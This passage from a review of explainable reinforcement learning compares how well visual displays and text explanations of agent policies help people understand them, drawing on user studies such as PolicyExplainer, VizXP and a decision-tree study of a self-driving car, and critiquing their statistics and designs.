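Each student then read nine explanations of the taxi's behaviour, three for each type of question. Each trial ended when the student told the administrator that they understood the explanation. After the nine trials, the student rated the explanations on scales from 1 to 7, then repeated the procedure with the other interface and a new set of states. The ten students completed 90 trials with each interface.

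At the end, the students had ten minutes to explore PolicyExplainer freely, this time with all three test problems and without the text interface. They thought aloud while playing a supervisor who has to report unexpected behaviour. Each session lasted 45 to 60 minutes in total.

### Times and abandoned trials

The average times, in seconds, were as follows:

| Question | PolicyExplainer | Text, completed trials only |
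|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
| Why not? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| When? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

Students with the text took about two and a half times as long as those with PolicyExplainer on "Why?" questions, and about one and a half times as long on "Why not?" questions. There was practically no difference on "When?" questions.

The text averages leave out the trials that students abandoned. Mishra and colleagues report several, across all three question types, and the students who gave up said the text was too verbose and difficult. The tie on "When?" could therefore hide an advantage for the display. The tie could also be real, because answering "When?" requires finding conditions across many states, and PolicyExplainer's users had to look at up to three flows to get even part of the answer.

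The published figures are not enough to settle this, because they leave out the number of abandoned trials, the spread of the times and the length of the sentences, and the researchers did not test the differences in time for statistical significance. The abandoned trials are still informative, because several students stopped reading the text even though they had only nine short tasks and an administrator was waiting for an answer. The paper doesn't mention anyone giving up on the visual version.

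### What U = 0 means

The most direct evidence on mental effort is a rating of whether the explanations "were easy to mentally process". The students answered as follows, where 7 means strong agreement:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, PolicyExplainer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Students, text | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 6.7 for PolicyExplainer and 2.7 for the text explanations. Mishra and colleagues compared the two rows with a Mann–Whitney U test and report U = 0 and p < .005.

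Pairing each of the ten ratings for PolicyExplainer with each of the ten for the text gives 100 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the text has the higher rating, with each tie counted as half. If the ratings were unrelated to the interface, the expected U would be 50. Here U is 0, because the lowest rating for PolicyExplainer is 6 and the highest for the text is 5.

The students also rated whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they increased trust in the agent. U was again 0 for ease of understanding. For trust, one student gave the text a 6 and four gave PolicyExplainer a 6, making four tied pairs that each count as half, so U was 2.

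The Mann–Whitney test is wrong for this design because it assumes that the two sets of ratings come from different people, and here the same ten students provided both. A paired test would use the difference between each student's ratings of the two interfaces. The mistake doesn't matter in this case, because every rating for PolicyExplainer is above every rating for the text, so all ten students must have found PolicyExplainer easier to process. If each student had been equally likely to favour either one, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 2 in 1,024, or about .002.

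All ten also said they preferred the visual explanations. Three mentioned mental effort without being asked about it in those words, and one said the text explanations "made no sense so I gave up". Four preferred PolicyExplainer's explanations because they were more succinct, which has little to do with pictures.

### Comments from three HIV researchers

The third test problem was a policy that recommends drugs for HIV patients. Its states consist of six medical measurements, such as the number of infected immune cells and the amount of free virus. The agent can recommend either of two types of drug, both, or neither.

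Mishra and colleagues showed PolicyExplainer and the text interface to three researchers who study HIV and vaccines, especially in low-income countries. All had at least four years of research experience but no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. Over several weeks of emails, video calls and joint sessions, all three found PolicyExplainer easy to use and understand, particularly compared with the text interface, and interpreted its explanations correctly.

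Two of them found the questions and answers helpful for thinking through different points of view. One said that the interface, and "Why not?" in particular, "makes us think and check about the other possibilities". The display may therefore have encouraged them to put more effort into understanding the policy (germane load), while sparing them the effort of reading.

One of them also wanted to see how confident the agent was instead of Q-values, and another wanted the agent to adapt to a physician's feedback. Most relevant here, a subject-matter expert who liked the visual display asked for more written annotation on the charts and the interface, which would make them "easier for us who don't know computer science".

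These comments are encouraging but weak evidence about effort. In the joint sessions, someone who knew PolicyExplainer well operated it while the HIV researcher decided what to look at. This is an established way to study how experts reason with a display, but it spared the researcher the work of learning the controls. The researchers provided no timings or ratings to compare with the students'. The students did operate the display themselves, and two of them asked for a tutorial or similar guidance. One commented that the visualisations were easy once someone had explained the interface.

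### Weighing the study

The two interfaces differed greatly in how much they showed at once, as well as in format. The text listed all conditions, while the display showed one rule at a time, so it gave students less to read. Several students praised brevity, which suggests that length mattered a good deal. Mishra and colleagues expected the text method to produce long run-on sentences even for the taxi, which was one reason they built PolicyExplainer. This is a fair criticism of that method, which they describe as the state of the art at the time, but a weak basis for a claim about text in general.

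PolicyExplainer also gave the students more help, because during the timed trials they could consult its other panels, including a picture of the taxi's grid, an animation of the rest of the trip and the Q-value of each action. All ten later said that the views of states and trajectories, together with the subgoal, helped them understand and check the explanations. So most of the benefit may have come from the picture of the grid, and very little from the flow drawing. In that case, a sentence next to the grid might have worked as well, as the multimedia principle would predict. On the other hand, the seven additional panels also gave the students more to look at, and they still rated the display as easy.

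The evidence on understanding is weaker than the evidence on effort. The students decided for themselves when they had understood an explanation. After each completed trial, they told the administrator how they interpreted the explanation, and the researchers judged every interpretation correct for both the text and PolicyExplainer. This shows only that students could restate what they had just read, since nobody asked them to predict what the taxi would do in a state they had not seen. It also gives no reason to think that PolicyExplainer led to better understanding than the text among students who finished, though some students did not finish the text trials.

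StackBot would have been a better choice for a prediction test than the taxi, whose moves are easy to guess. In StackBot, a robot that can carry two boxes at a time has learned to carry only one. The researchers describe an imaginary user who discovers this by asking questions. He sees the robot move east from a square with a box on it, asks why it did not pick up the box, and then asks when it does pick up boxes. The answer is that it does so only when it is carrying nothing.

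Common sense gives the wrong prediction here, so a correct prediction would show that the explanation had worked. The students in the study found StackBot the most interesting of the three problems, and one singled out the "Why not?" question as useful. But they explored it only with PolicyExplainer, so it is unclear whether the text would have revealed the same behaviour. Readers would easily notice a sentence such as "I pick up a box when I am at a box and carrying nothing".

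The study measured mental effort with one question, which each student answered once per interface. Each answer covers all nine trials, so it can't show whether "When?" questions felt as hard with the display as the times suggest. The students also rated the two interfaces one after the other, and the contrast may have widened the gap between the ratings. They may also have guessed which interface their own university's researchers had built and rated it higher out of politeness. Politeness and contrast could account for part of a four-point difference on a seven-point scale, but hardly all of it, and neither explains why students gave up.

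Ten computer science students found PolicyExplainer's short, interactive display easier to process than a sentence listing every condition, and they were faster with it when the question concerned a single decision. This finding is narrower than Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that their visual explanations are preferable to program-generated text. It is unknown whether the drawing helped beyond being brief. To find out, researchers would have to give one group the flow for State 31 and another the first 20 words of the text, with the same panels beside both.

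## The case for text, if it is kept short

The students who abandoned text explanations in PolicyExplainer's test were reading sentences that listed every condition for an action. People rarely explain decisions to each other that way, and advocates of text argue that such explanations fail because of the exhaustive detail rather than the text format.

For the taxi in State 31, a short explanation could be: "I go south because the passenger is waiting at Yellow, below and to the left. Going west first would be just as quick." A reader can understand these 23 words without a colour key or an introduction to decision trees. The second sentence also shows that south and west are equally quick, which PolicyExplainer's pairs of rules would hide.

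Words such as "because", "so that", "unless" and "never" express relations that drawings have no standard sign for. A picture of the StackBot robot with one box looks the same whether or not the robot would ever pick up a second. The sentence "I never carry more than one box, although I have room for two" makes clear that it would not. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which laypeople benefited from explanations in ordinary language, partly because these require no specialised knowledge.

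However, causes can also be presented in an interactive display. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes one that adds a small causal model to each step of a strategy game, and the researchers showed it to eight experienced players. Text can also require background knowledge, since a sentence about "supply depots" is little use to someone who doesn't know what they do in the game.

### Ways to shorten an explanation

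The most obvious way to shorten a text explanation is to give only a few causes. The taxi's route depends on its own square, the passenger's location and the walls, but most people who ask why it moved south will be satisfied with the passenger's location. The designer needs a rule for choosing causes, because readers differ in what they already know.

A contrast helps when the reader has an alternative in mind. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed a method for such cases. They objected that Hayes and Shah's explanations covered what an agent does but not why, and wanted to explain actions by their consequences. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, and a user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The program adds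 two sets of Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the values the agent has learned. Q_I adds enough value to the actions the user asked about that the agent prefers them near the current state, and this bonus fades with distance from that state. An agent that acts on the sum, Q_f, follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its own policy. The program simulates both policies, translates the results into outcomes such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and can leave out any outcome they share. For example, if both routes pass through the forest, but the agent's route reaches the goal and the user's route ends in a trap, the explanation can mention only the goal and the trap.

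Abstraction replaces many states with one phrase. "The taxi drives to its next stop" covers every move in seven words, but a reader can't tell from it which way the taxi goes around a wall. It is also easy to leave out exceptions, which may matter most to someone checking an agent for safety.

Follow-up questions let an explanation start short and grow only where the reader wants more. The imaginary StackBot user needed just two questions to understand the robot, but he asked them because he had seen it leave a box behind. Someone who has not noticed anything odd may stop after the first answer, whereas a longer text could have covered the odd behaviour without a question.

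### A causal explanation and its test

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, proposed a rule for selecting causes. Their agent plays a simplified StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack an enemy base. The researchers first draw a graph of causes and effects, in which more supply depots lead to more soldiers, and more soldiers lead to more destroyed enemy units and buildings. While the agent learns to play, the program estimates equations for how each action changes these quantities. The graph and the equations together form an action influence model.

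To answer a "Why?" question, the program follows the graph from the action to the rewards. Naming every step could overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the first and last, which are the action's immediate effect and the goal it serves. For a "Why not?" question, it does the same for the alternative action and looks for differences between the two.

Suppose the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and is building another depot. A user asks why it does not build barracks. The program calculates that three depots would be the best number and compares this with the current one. In slightly smoother wording than the original template, the answer is:

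> Because it is better to build a supply depot now and have more of them. The goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

This answer is short, but it could be more helpful. It compares one depot with three using only the word "more", and it doesn't mention barracks, although the user asked about them. "We have one supply depot and should have three" would be shorter and more informative.

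Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, divided evenly among four conditions. Participants watched clips of the game, and all but the group without explanations could ask "Why?" and "Why not?" questions about them. They then saw eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
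|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables relevant to the action, without causes | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than the relevant variables (p = .034) or no explanation (p = .006). The group without explanations scored little better than 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the averages corresponded to 68% correct predictions with causal explanations and 53% without explanations.

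The more detailed version did not significantly improve on the simpler one (p = .735), which gives some support for brevity but doesn't show that detail was harmful. People who asked more follow-up questions did not score significantly higher either.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from text. Participants saw each sentence with a picture of the relevant part of the causal graph, and the group that read about relevant variables had a graph as well. The study therefore supports explaining causes, but not replacing pictures with words. The method also requires someone to draw a correct causal graph in advance. The models predicted the next action with 91% to 95% accuracy for the StarCraft agent, but only 68% to 74% for an agent in the taxi problem.

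*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this method by adding a future action. The idea came from 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about a StarCraft agent. In them, people often mentioned a later action that the current one makes possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks.

In one example, a 28-word causal explanation states that the agent trains a soldier to have more soldiers, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The "distal" version has 37 words because it adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 soldiers and that training another enables an attack.

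Ninety people used the explanations in three scenarios. With the distal version, they correctly predicted the agent's next action 60% of the time in a battle and 80% in a rescue mission, compared with 38% and 62% without an explanation. These results were not significantly better than with the shorter causal version. But in the third scenario, where people chose their own next action to help the agent, 81% of choices were correct with the distal version, 50% with the causal version and 46% without an explanation.

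The extra nine words seem to have been worth reading in that scenario, perhaps because they came close to telling people what the agent needed next. A designer who cut them to save effort would have removed the most useful part of the sentence. However, neither study measured effort, so we can't tell from them whether the longer sentence took more effort to read.

### Is a shorter explanation easier?

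People don't always want the shortest explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 participants pairs of explanations of the agent that crosses the grid, and asked which one better helped them understand its behaviour and which properties had influenced their choice. Participants favoured explanations that covered the policy rather than a single action, and that gave ample information.

This small pilot study measured preferences, not effort or understanding. The researchers point out that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. People can also want both ample information and few words, since a short sentence about strategy can cover many states.

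*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured how long people took to use shorter and longer explanations. The study presented policies as decision trees, so its results concern the length and content of explanations rather than the choice between text and pictures.

Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in the lower half and down in the upper half, and stays put if something blocks her way. Participants then predicted the moves of a second player. A complete tree gave an action at the end of every branch. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the second player differed from Alice, and otherwise ended in "same as Alice". Small trees had four or five outcomes and large ones had nine or ten.

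| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = .052) | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete (p = .004) | Complete |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = .68) | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | Complete (p < .01) | No significant difference |

The contrastive tree was never significantly faster to use, even when it was about half the size of the complete one. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two types of tree in any of the four conditions.

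A likely reason is that the contrastive tree, though it showed fewer outcomes, relied on the reader's memory. In half of the questions, people who reached the end of a branch had the extra step of recalling Alice's rule and applying it to the maze.

This is a serious problem for global contrastive explanations, but less so for answers to "Why not?" questions. Someone who asks why the taxi did not go east already has the alternative in mind and doesn't need to memorise a second policy. The sample may also have favoured people who are good with decision trees, because the researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions twice. The researchers suspect that contrastive explanations would do better against complete trees too large to fit comfortably on a screen.

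More material can reduce effort if it answers the reader's question. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people to find out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw generated images of what the robot's surroundings should have looked like for it to choose the right action. The researchers report that this group had a lower cognitive load, measured with the NASA-TLX. The extra material was pictures, so the result doesn't favour text, but it does show that an explanation's length is not a reliable guide to the effort it takes.

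### Short messages during a game

Reading an explanation is harder when the reader also has to act. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook together. The agent chooses subtasks, and the program turns them into messages like "I want to put onion in pot".

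In a pilot test, a constant stream of these messages overwhelmed players, even though each was only a few words long. The researchers then limited messages to moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the player was in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between them.

In the main experiment, 14 people played without explanations, 14 saw text messages and 10 heard the same messages as speech. Players without explanations averaged 125.00 points, and the other two groups averaged 114.17 together (p = .136). Text and speech led to similar scores (p = .745), and NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly between the groups on any scale.

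The explanations could have harmed performance considerably or helped slightly, so the experiment does not show that they made no difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the means and standard deviations, runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect effects of the size they observed. If explanations changed scores by half a standard deviation, an experiment with groups of this size would find a significant difference only about three times in ten.

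The workload result is even less conclusive because the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes it harder for any one difference to be statistically significant. If they divided the usual threshold of .05 by six, the number of scales, a comparison between two groups of 14 people would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation less than one time in ten.

To show that two conditions take equal effort, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Suppose they choose 5 points on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale, and ratings have a standard deviation of 15. With 14 people per group, even if the observed difference were zero, the true difference could plausibly be up to about 10 points in either direction (using the 90% interval that is standard for such tests). They would need about 50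 people per group to narrow this to 5 points.

Workload may also have been similar because some people didn't read the text messages. Several people in the text group said they did not notice the explanations until later sessions, so reading them would have added no effort before then. Nobody in the speech group said this. Players who heard the messages also improved fastest, by 11.2 points per session, compared with 8.0 for text and 5.4 without explanations. These differences were not significant either (p = .236), but they are a reason to test whether explanations help people learn, even if scores are no higher at first.

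### Policy explanations written by language models

The explanations of the StarCraft agent sound stiff because they came from fixed templates. A language model can generate new wording and combine several conditions into a statement of the agent's goal.

Zhang and colleagues use this ability to explain agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Like Mishra and colleagues, they fit a decision tree to the policy and extract the path for the current state. They then give a language model this path, a description of the task and some examples, and ask it to explain the action. For example, if the path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, the model can infer that the agent is exploring and ignoring the rubble it has found.

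In their study, 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanations came from the method just described, a language model given a sample of the agent's states and actions instead of the path, a template that put the path into words, or a human expert.

The odds of a correct prediction (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were 4 times as high with the path-based explanations as with no explanation. A rise from 50% to 80% correct, for example, would quadruple the odds. The odds with path-based explanations were also 14 times as high as with the explanations from sampled behaviour and 18 times as high as with the template. People therefore seem to have predicted less accurately with either of the last two types than with no explanation.

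The template and the language model started from the same path, so missing conditions can't explain the template's poor result. Readers apparently needed help understanding what the conditions meant. A short text that only restates the path is therefore a weak test of what text can do, and a drawing of the same path might have the same problem.

Participants' predictions with the path-based explanations did not differ significantly from those with the expert's. As with the cooking game, this doesn't show that the two kinds of explanation were equally good, especially with only 29 participants. People clearly preferred the expert's explanations. They did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those from sampled behaviour, even though the path-based ones led to much better predictions. Some explained in interviews that an explanation that did not fit the agent's current strategy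 could still be valid for another.

Explaining only the current decision can also make the next one harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a language model in place of human readers. When a rescue agent was about to complete its immediate goal, the model predicted the following action correctly in 40% of cases with path-based explanations, compared with 65% when it had no information about the agent's behaviour. The path explained why the agent was finishing one task but contained little about what it would do afterwards.

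Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used a language model to explain whole policies. Their program records 50 runs of an agent in a small grid world, describes each observation and action in words, and prompts GPT-4 Turbo to summarise the agent's behaviour. It generates ten summaries and selects one that is neither the most general nor the most specific. According to one summary, an agent turns towards the nearest key or door after identifying it. Six experts wrote their own summaries, which largely agreed with the language model's.

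In a user study, people preferred these summaries to videos of selected moments from the agent's runs, and identified agents at least as well from the summaries. This is good evidence for text as a global explanation, but viewers had to find the pattern themselves in a few clips, while readers were given one that the language model had already extracted from 50 runs.

Newer language models have surpassed those used in both studies, so current explanations may be better written. The main results concern predictions, preferences and identifying agents, not mental effort. Lower effort would also be hard to interpret, because participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues could not reliably detect invented facts, and people who accept a fluent summary without checking it may find it very easy to read.

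## The same content shown as a picture and as text

The test of PolicyExplainer did not establish whether the drawing itself made a difference. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this by showing people a self-driving car's policy in several formats with the same content. People predicted the car's actions better with a drawn decision tree than with text, but they rated a simplified text as more useful.

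### One driving policy in four formats

The car drives on a simulated one-way highway with three lanes. The researchers took its policy from a collection of 200 decision trees that online workers had built for this highway. They chose a complete tree of depth three, the largest size in the collection. Like the warehouse robot's tree, it has seven tests and eight outcomes.

Participants saw the whole policy in one of four formats:

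- **Tree:** a drawing of the decision tree.
- **Basic text:** a paragraph that puts the tree into words.
- **Simplified text:** the same description in simpler language, with indentation.
- **Program:** a set of if–else statements, much like the nested outline of the robot's rules.

Tambwekar and Gombolay describe all four formats as "perfectly sound and complete", meaning that each one represents the whole policy accurately. If so, the formats are informationally equivalent, and any difference in results comes from the presentation.

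The source of the basic text is not entirely clear. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes it as part of the collection, in which workers explained their own trees in about 92 words on average. According to the 2024 paper, a template generated it from the tree. A template goes through the tree branch by branch, while a person may group some branches or describe them loosely. The researchers checked the workers' descriptions against the trees, so either kind of text could be complete.

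The 2022 preprint, which is mainly about turning people's descriptions of a policy into a working policy, reports the same estimates from the same 231 participants as the 2024 paper. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, does too. All three publications describe one experiment, so they are not replications.

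The researchers recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $4 each. Everyone first watched a one-minute video of the car. In one version it reached a finish line and in the other it crashed, although it followed the same policy in both. Participants then watched four eight-second clips. After each one, they predicted what the car would do next by choosing from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rated their confidence. They then repeated the four predictions with an explanation in one of the formats and filled in a questionnaire. The session took 18 minutes on average.

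### Scoring the predictions

Tambwekar and Gombolay counted correct predictions and also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

score = Σ c_after · δ_after − Σ c_before · δ_before

Each sum covers the four clips, before or after the participant received the explanation. The value of δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The value of c is the person's confidence, which rises in steps of 0.2 from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). Suppose a participant answers as follows (the answers are invented):

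| Clip | Before the explanation | Points | With the explanation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, very confident | +0.8 | Right, extremely confident | +1.0 |
| 2 | Wrong, moderately confident | −0.6 | Right, very confident | +0.8 |
| 3 | Wrong, slightly confident | −0.4 | Wrong, moderately confident | −0.6 |
| 4 | Right, moderately confident | +0.6 | Right, very confident | +0.8 |
| Sum | | +0.4 | | +2.0 |

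The score is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6, on a scale from −8 to 8. This person gained one correct prediction and became more confident about the other two, but lost 0.2 points for growing more confident about a wrong answer.

The score penalises false confidence, which matters when people supervise a car, but it mixes what people know with how sure they feel. Someone who predicted all four clips correctly both times, and went from "moderately" to "extremely" confident, would also score 4 × 1.0 − 4 × 0.6 = 1.6. The number of correct predictions is therefore easier to interpret. When the researchers compared formats on this number, they adjusted for how many clips each person had predicted correctly before the explanation.

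No group answered the questions twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the clips again. This makes it hard to tell how much any format helped in absolute terms, but the effect should be the same for all four.

### Better predictions with the tree

Participants with the tree made more correct predictions than those with the basic text (estimated difference 1.138, p < .01) or the simplified text (1.257, p < .001). These differences are large for a four-question test. Their 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors, are about 0.4 to 1.8 for the basic text and 0.5 to 2.0 for the simplified text. Participants with the tree still did better when the researchers weighted correct answers by confidence.

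This is better evidence for pictures than the PolicyExplainer study, because the tree left nothing out. It also fits Larkin and Simon's account, in which a diagram mainly helps people find the part they need. Someone who has just watched a clip can follow three tests down the tree, whereas a reader of the text has to find the sentence that applies.

The program complicates this conclusion because it is text but has the nested structure of the tree. On the score that includes confidence, the tree was 2.517 points ahead of the simplified text, and the program was 1.414 points ahead. More than half of the tree's lead on this score could therefore come from organisation rather than drawing. The remaining 1.1 points could come from the drawing or from non-programmers' difficulty with code. A difference of 1.1 would be only just significant if the groups were about equal in size.

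Indentation alone can't explain the program's advantage, since the simplified text was indented too. The simplified text may have been repetitive, as one participant complained that it had separate statements for left and right that the researchers could have combined. A better text might have narrowed the gap, but so might a better tree, since another participant struggled with the tree and wanted animated instructions.

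### Better ratings for the simplified text

The researchers adapted their questionnaire from an earlier one about online services. It combines the Technology Acceptance Model, which researchers use to predict whether people will adopt a technology, with questions about trust. The other questions cover perceived usefulness, ease of use, attitude and intention to use. The formats compared as follows:

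| Rating | Significant differences between formats |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Simplified text above tree (p < .05) and program (p < .001) |
| Ease of use | Tree, basic text and simplified text all above program (p < .001) |
| Intention to use | Simplified text above program (p < .05) |
| Trust | None |

Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found text more usable than the tree but understood the car better with the tree. The usability conclusion rests on the usefulness ratings, and only the simplified text was rated more useful than the tree. The estimated difference was 29.098, but the researchers had transformed the ratings to suit their statistical model, so this figure is not in points on the rating scale and doesn't show how large the difference was in practice.

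Ease of use is closer to mental effort, and on this scale only the program stood out. That doesn't prove that the tree and the texts were equally easy, but it doesn't support the idea that the texts were easier. The questions are also a poor substitute for a workload scale. One asks whether it would be easy to learn to operate "this explainable agent", which could refer to the car as much as to the explanation. The experiment included no NASA-TLX or other workload scale, and the researchers report only the average length of the whole session, so the results do not show whether text or the tree took less effort.

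The ratings also depend on factors unrelated to the format. People who had seen the car reach the finish line reported a significantly better attitude than those who had seen it crash, although which video they saw had no significant effect on how well they could apply the explanation.

People found the simplified text more useful even though it helped them less. Each participant saw only one format, so nobody knew that another would have led to better predictions. The published procedure does not mention any feedback on the answers either, so people probably had to judge the explanation by how it felt. One participant thought the simplified text "really helped" because it showed how the car would interact with the world around it. A text can give readers this general idea and still make it hard to find the action for a particular clip.

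The design has an advantage over PolicyExplainer's because participants could not rate one format lower just for looking clumsy next to another. For the same reason, the ratings do not show which format people would choose if they saw them all.

### A bar chart and its wording

Pietroianu's bachelor's thesis, *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (2024), describes a smaller study that also matched a picture with a text. Forty people supervised a robot in a simulated burning building. The robot explained how it had judged the sensitivity of each situation from factors such as the temperature and the number of victims. Half the participants saw this explanation as a bar chart, and half read a text that Pietroianu had written to give the same information.

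On average, the text group reported more trust in the robot's abilities (5.89 against 5.37 on a scale from 0 to 7) and slightly more satisfaction with the explanations (4.08 against 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5). Average moral trust was also higher in the text group, but the median was marginally higher in the chart group (6.00 against 5.94), so a few very low ratings in the chart group probably explain the difference in averages.

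These results are weak evidence about the formats, because the two groups differed from the start. Fourteen of the 20 people who saw the text had a university degree, compared with three of the 20 who saw the chart, and the text group was also more inclined to trust in general. Pietroianu did not measure workload.

### Explaining a plan to someone with the wrong idea

VizXP, the display by Kumar and colleagues, is instead meant for people who understand what an agent will do but find it wrong because they are mistaken about the task. Suppose a delivery program sends a package by truck to an airport, by plane to another city and by a second truck to its destination. Someone who thinks planes can land anywhere will wonder why the program uses trucks.

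Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati treat explanation in such cases as a "model reconciliation problem". A model here is a description of the task, including what each action requires and what it changes. The agent's plan is the best one in its own model but not in the user's. To explain the plan, the agent suggests changes to the user's model until the plan is the best one there too. In symbols:

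M_new = (M_user ∪ ε⁺) \ ε⁻

M_user is the user's model, ε⁺ contains the facts the explanation adds, and ε⁻ contains those it removes. Kumar and colleagues define the best explanation as the one with the fewest changes. For the delivery, the explanation needs to add just one fact, that planes can fly only between airports.

They distinguish two types of explanation. A domain-based explanation corrects the user's beliefs about actions, such as where planes can fly. A problem-based explanation corrects the user's beliefs about the starting situation or the goal, such as where the package is.

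A plan covers less than a policy because it is a sequence of actions for one starting situation and one goal. VizXP can therefore show every step of the user's plan in order, which would not work for the taxi's 500 states.

### How VizXP draws a mistake

VizXP has two linked pictures. One shows the actions in the user's plan, each with its preconditions at the top and its effects at the bottom. A precondition must be true before the agent can take the action. For example, a truck can pick up a package only if both are in the same place.

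Each precondition appears as a line, or "flow", that runs into the action. Its colour shows what the explanation has to do with it:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Grey | The explanation does not affect this condition |
| Green | The action requires this condition, and it is met |
| Yellow | The action requires this condition, but it is missing |
| Red | This condition is wrong |

If the user's plan includes a flight from a place without an airport, the missing airport appears in yellow at that step. The user can see at a glance where the plan fails and then look at the condition to find out why.

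The design simplifies an earlier program called Conductor, which draws every fact as a route through the whole plan, a little like a metro map. Kumar and colleagues thought that long plans with many facts would overwhelm users, so they show only the flows into and out of each action. Users can still call up a fact's full history.

The other picture is a map of the situation at each step. Circles stand for cities and places, and icons stand for trucks, planes and packages that move as the plan progresses. The map highlights the objects involved in a mistake in the same colours.

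### VizXP's test against text

Kumar and colleagues, who published VizXP at a planning conference in 2022, tested it on 200 people online. The task involved two cities with two places each, two trucks, two planes and one package. Planes could land only at "hubs", and each city had one.

The program can explain a mistake only if the user's beliefs are known, so the researchers gave everyone a faulty description of the task. Half of the descriptions left out the fact that planes need hubs, and the other half gave the wrong starting place for the package. Participants first made a plan that would work if their description were correct, using a function that let them test it. The researchers then told those who succeeded about the errors and gave them an explanation, either with VizXP or as text alone. These participants answered seven questions about the explanation and then corrected their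 plans without the test function.

The analysis covers 169 people, after excluding 30 who failed to make a valid first plan and one who failed the attention checks. The two groups lost similar numbers (14 with VizXP and 17 with text), so the exclusions probably did not favour either group.

| | VizXP (86 people) | Text (83 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | .022 |
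| Share who corrected their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | .41 |
| Seconds to correct the plan, if successful | 203 | 251 | .48 |

People with VizXP answered more questions correctly than people with text, by about two-thirds of a question on average. The result is probably sound, although the sample size printed with the test is 193 and the analysis included 169 people. The advantage was similar for domain-based explanations (5.09 against 4.48 correct answers) and problem-based ones (5.72 against 5.02).

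The other two differences were not significant. For the share of corrected plans, the 95% interval, calculated from the two percentages, runs from 7 points in favour of text to 21 points in favour of VizXP. Kumar and colleagues expect that a larger study would find a significant difference if the percentages stayed the same. That is true of any difference, however small, and the percentages might not stay the same in a larger study.

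They also point out that 11 people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still failed to correct their plans. They attribute this to slips rather than misunderstanding, and regard the questions as the better measure. Alternatively, some people may have been able to answer questions about the explanation but not apply it.

Kumar and colleagues did not use a workload scale. The nearest thing to a measure of effort is the time taken to correct a plan, but this excludes the time spent reading the explanation and answering the questions, and it leaves out everyone who failed.

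### Were the two versions equivalent?

The VizXP screen included the text explanation below the two pictures, so the study compared pictures plus text with text alone. That suits the multimedia principle, on which the researchers based their hypothesis, but the higher score can't show that replacing text with pictures would help. Some people in the VizXP group may have read the text and hardly looked at the pictures.

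VizXP users could also see which step failed and where the package would be at that point, while readers of the text had to work this out by going through the plan in their heads. A person who knows their own plan, the starting situation and the corrected rule can do this, so the pictures may have added no information that readers of the text could not infer. A text that named the faulty step ("Your second flight fails because it does not start at a hub") would have spared them much of this work.

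The two groups had also practised with different tools. The VizXP group made their first plans with the display, so that they would be familiar with it when they received the explanation. The text group made theirs with a list of steps that marked incorrect actions. Going through the first plan on an animated map may have helped people understand the task itself before they received any explanation. VizXP therefore has a real advantage for people who use the whole program, but some of that advantage may not come from the explanations.

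### Readers with computing experience

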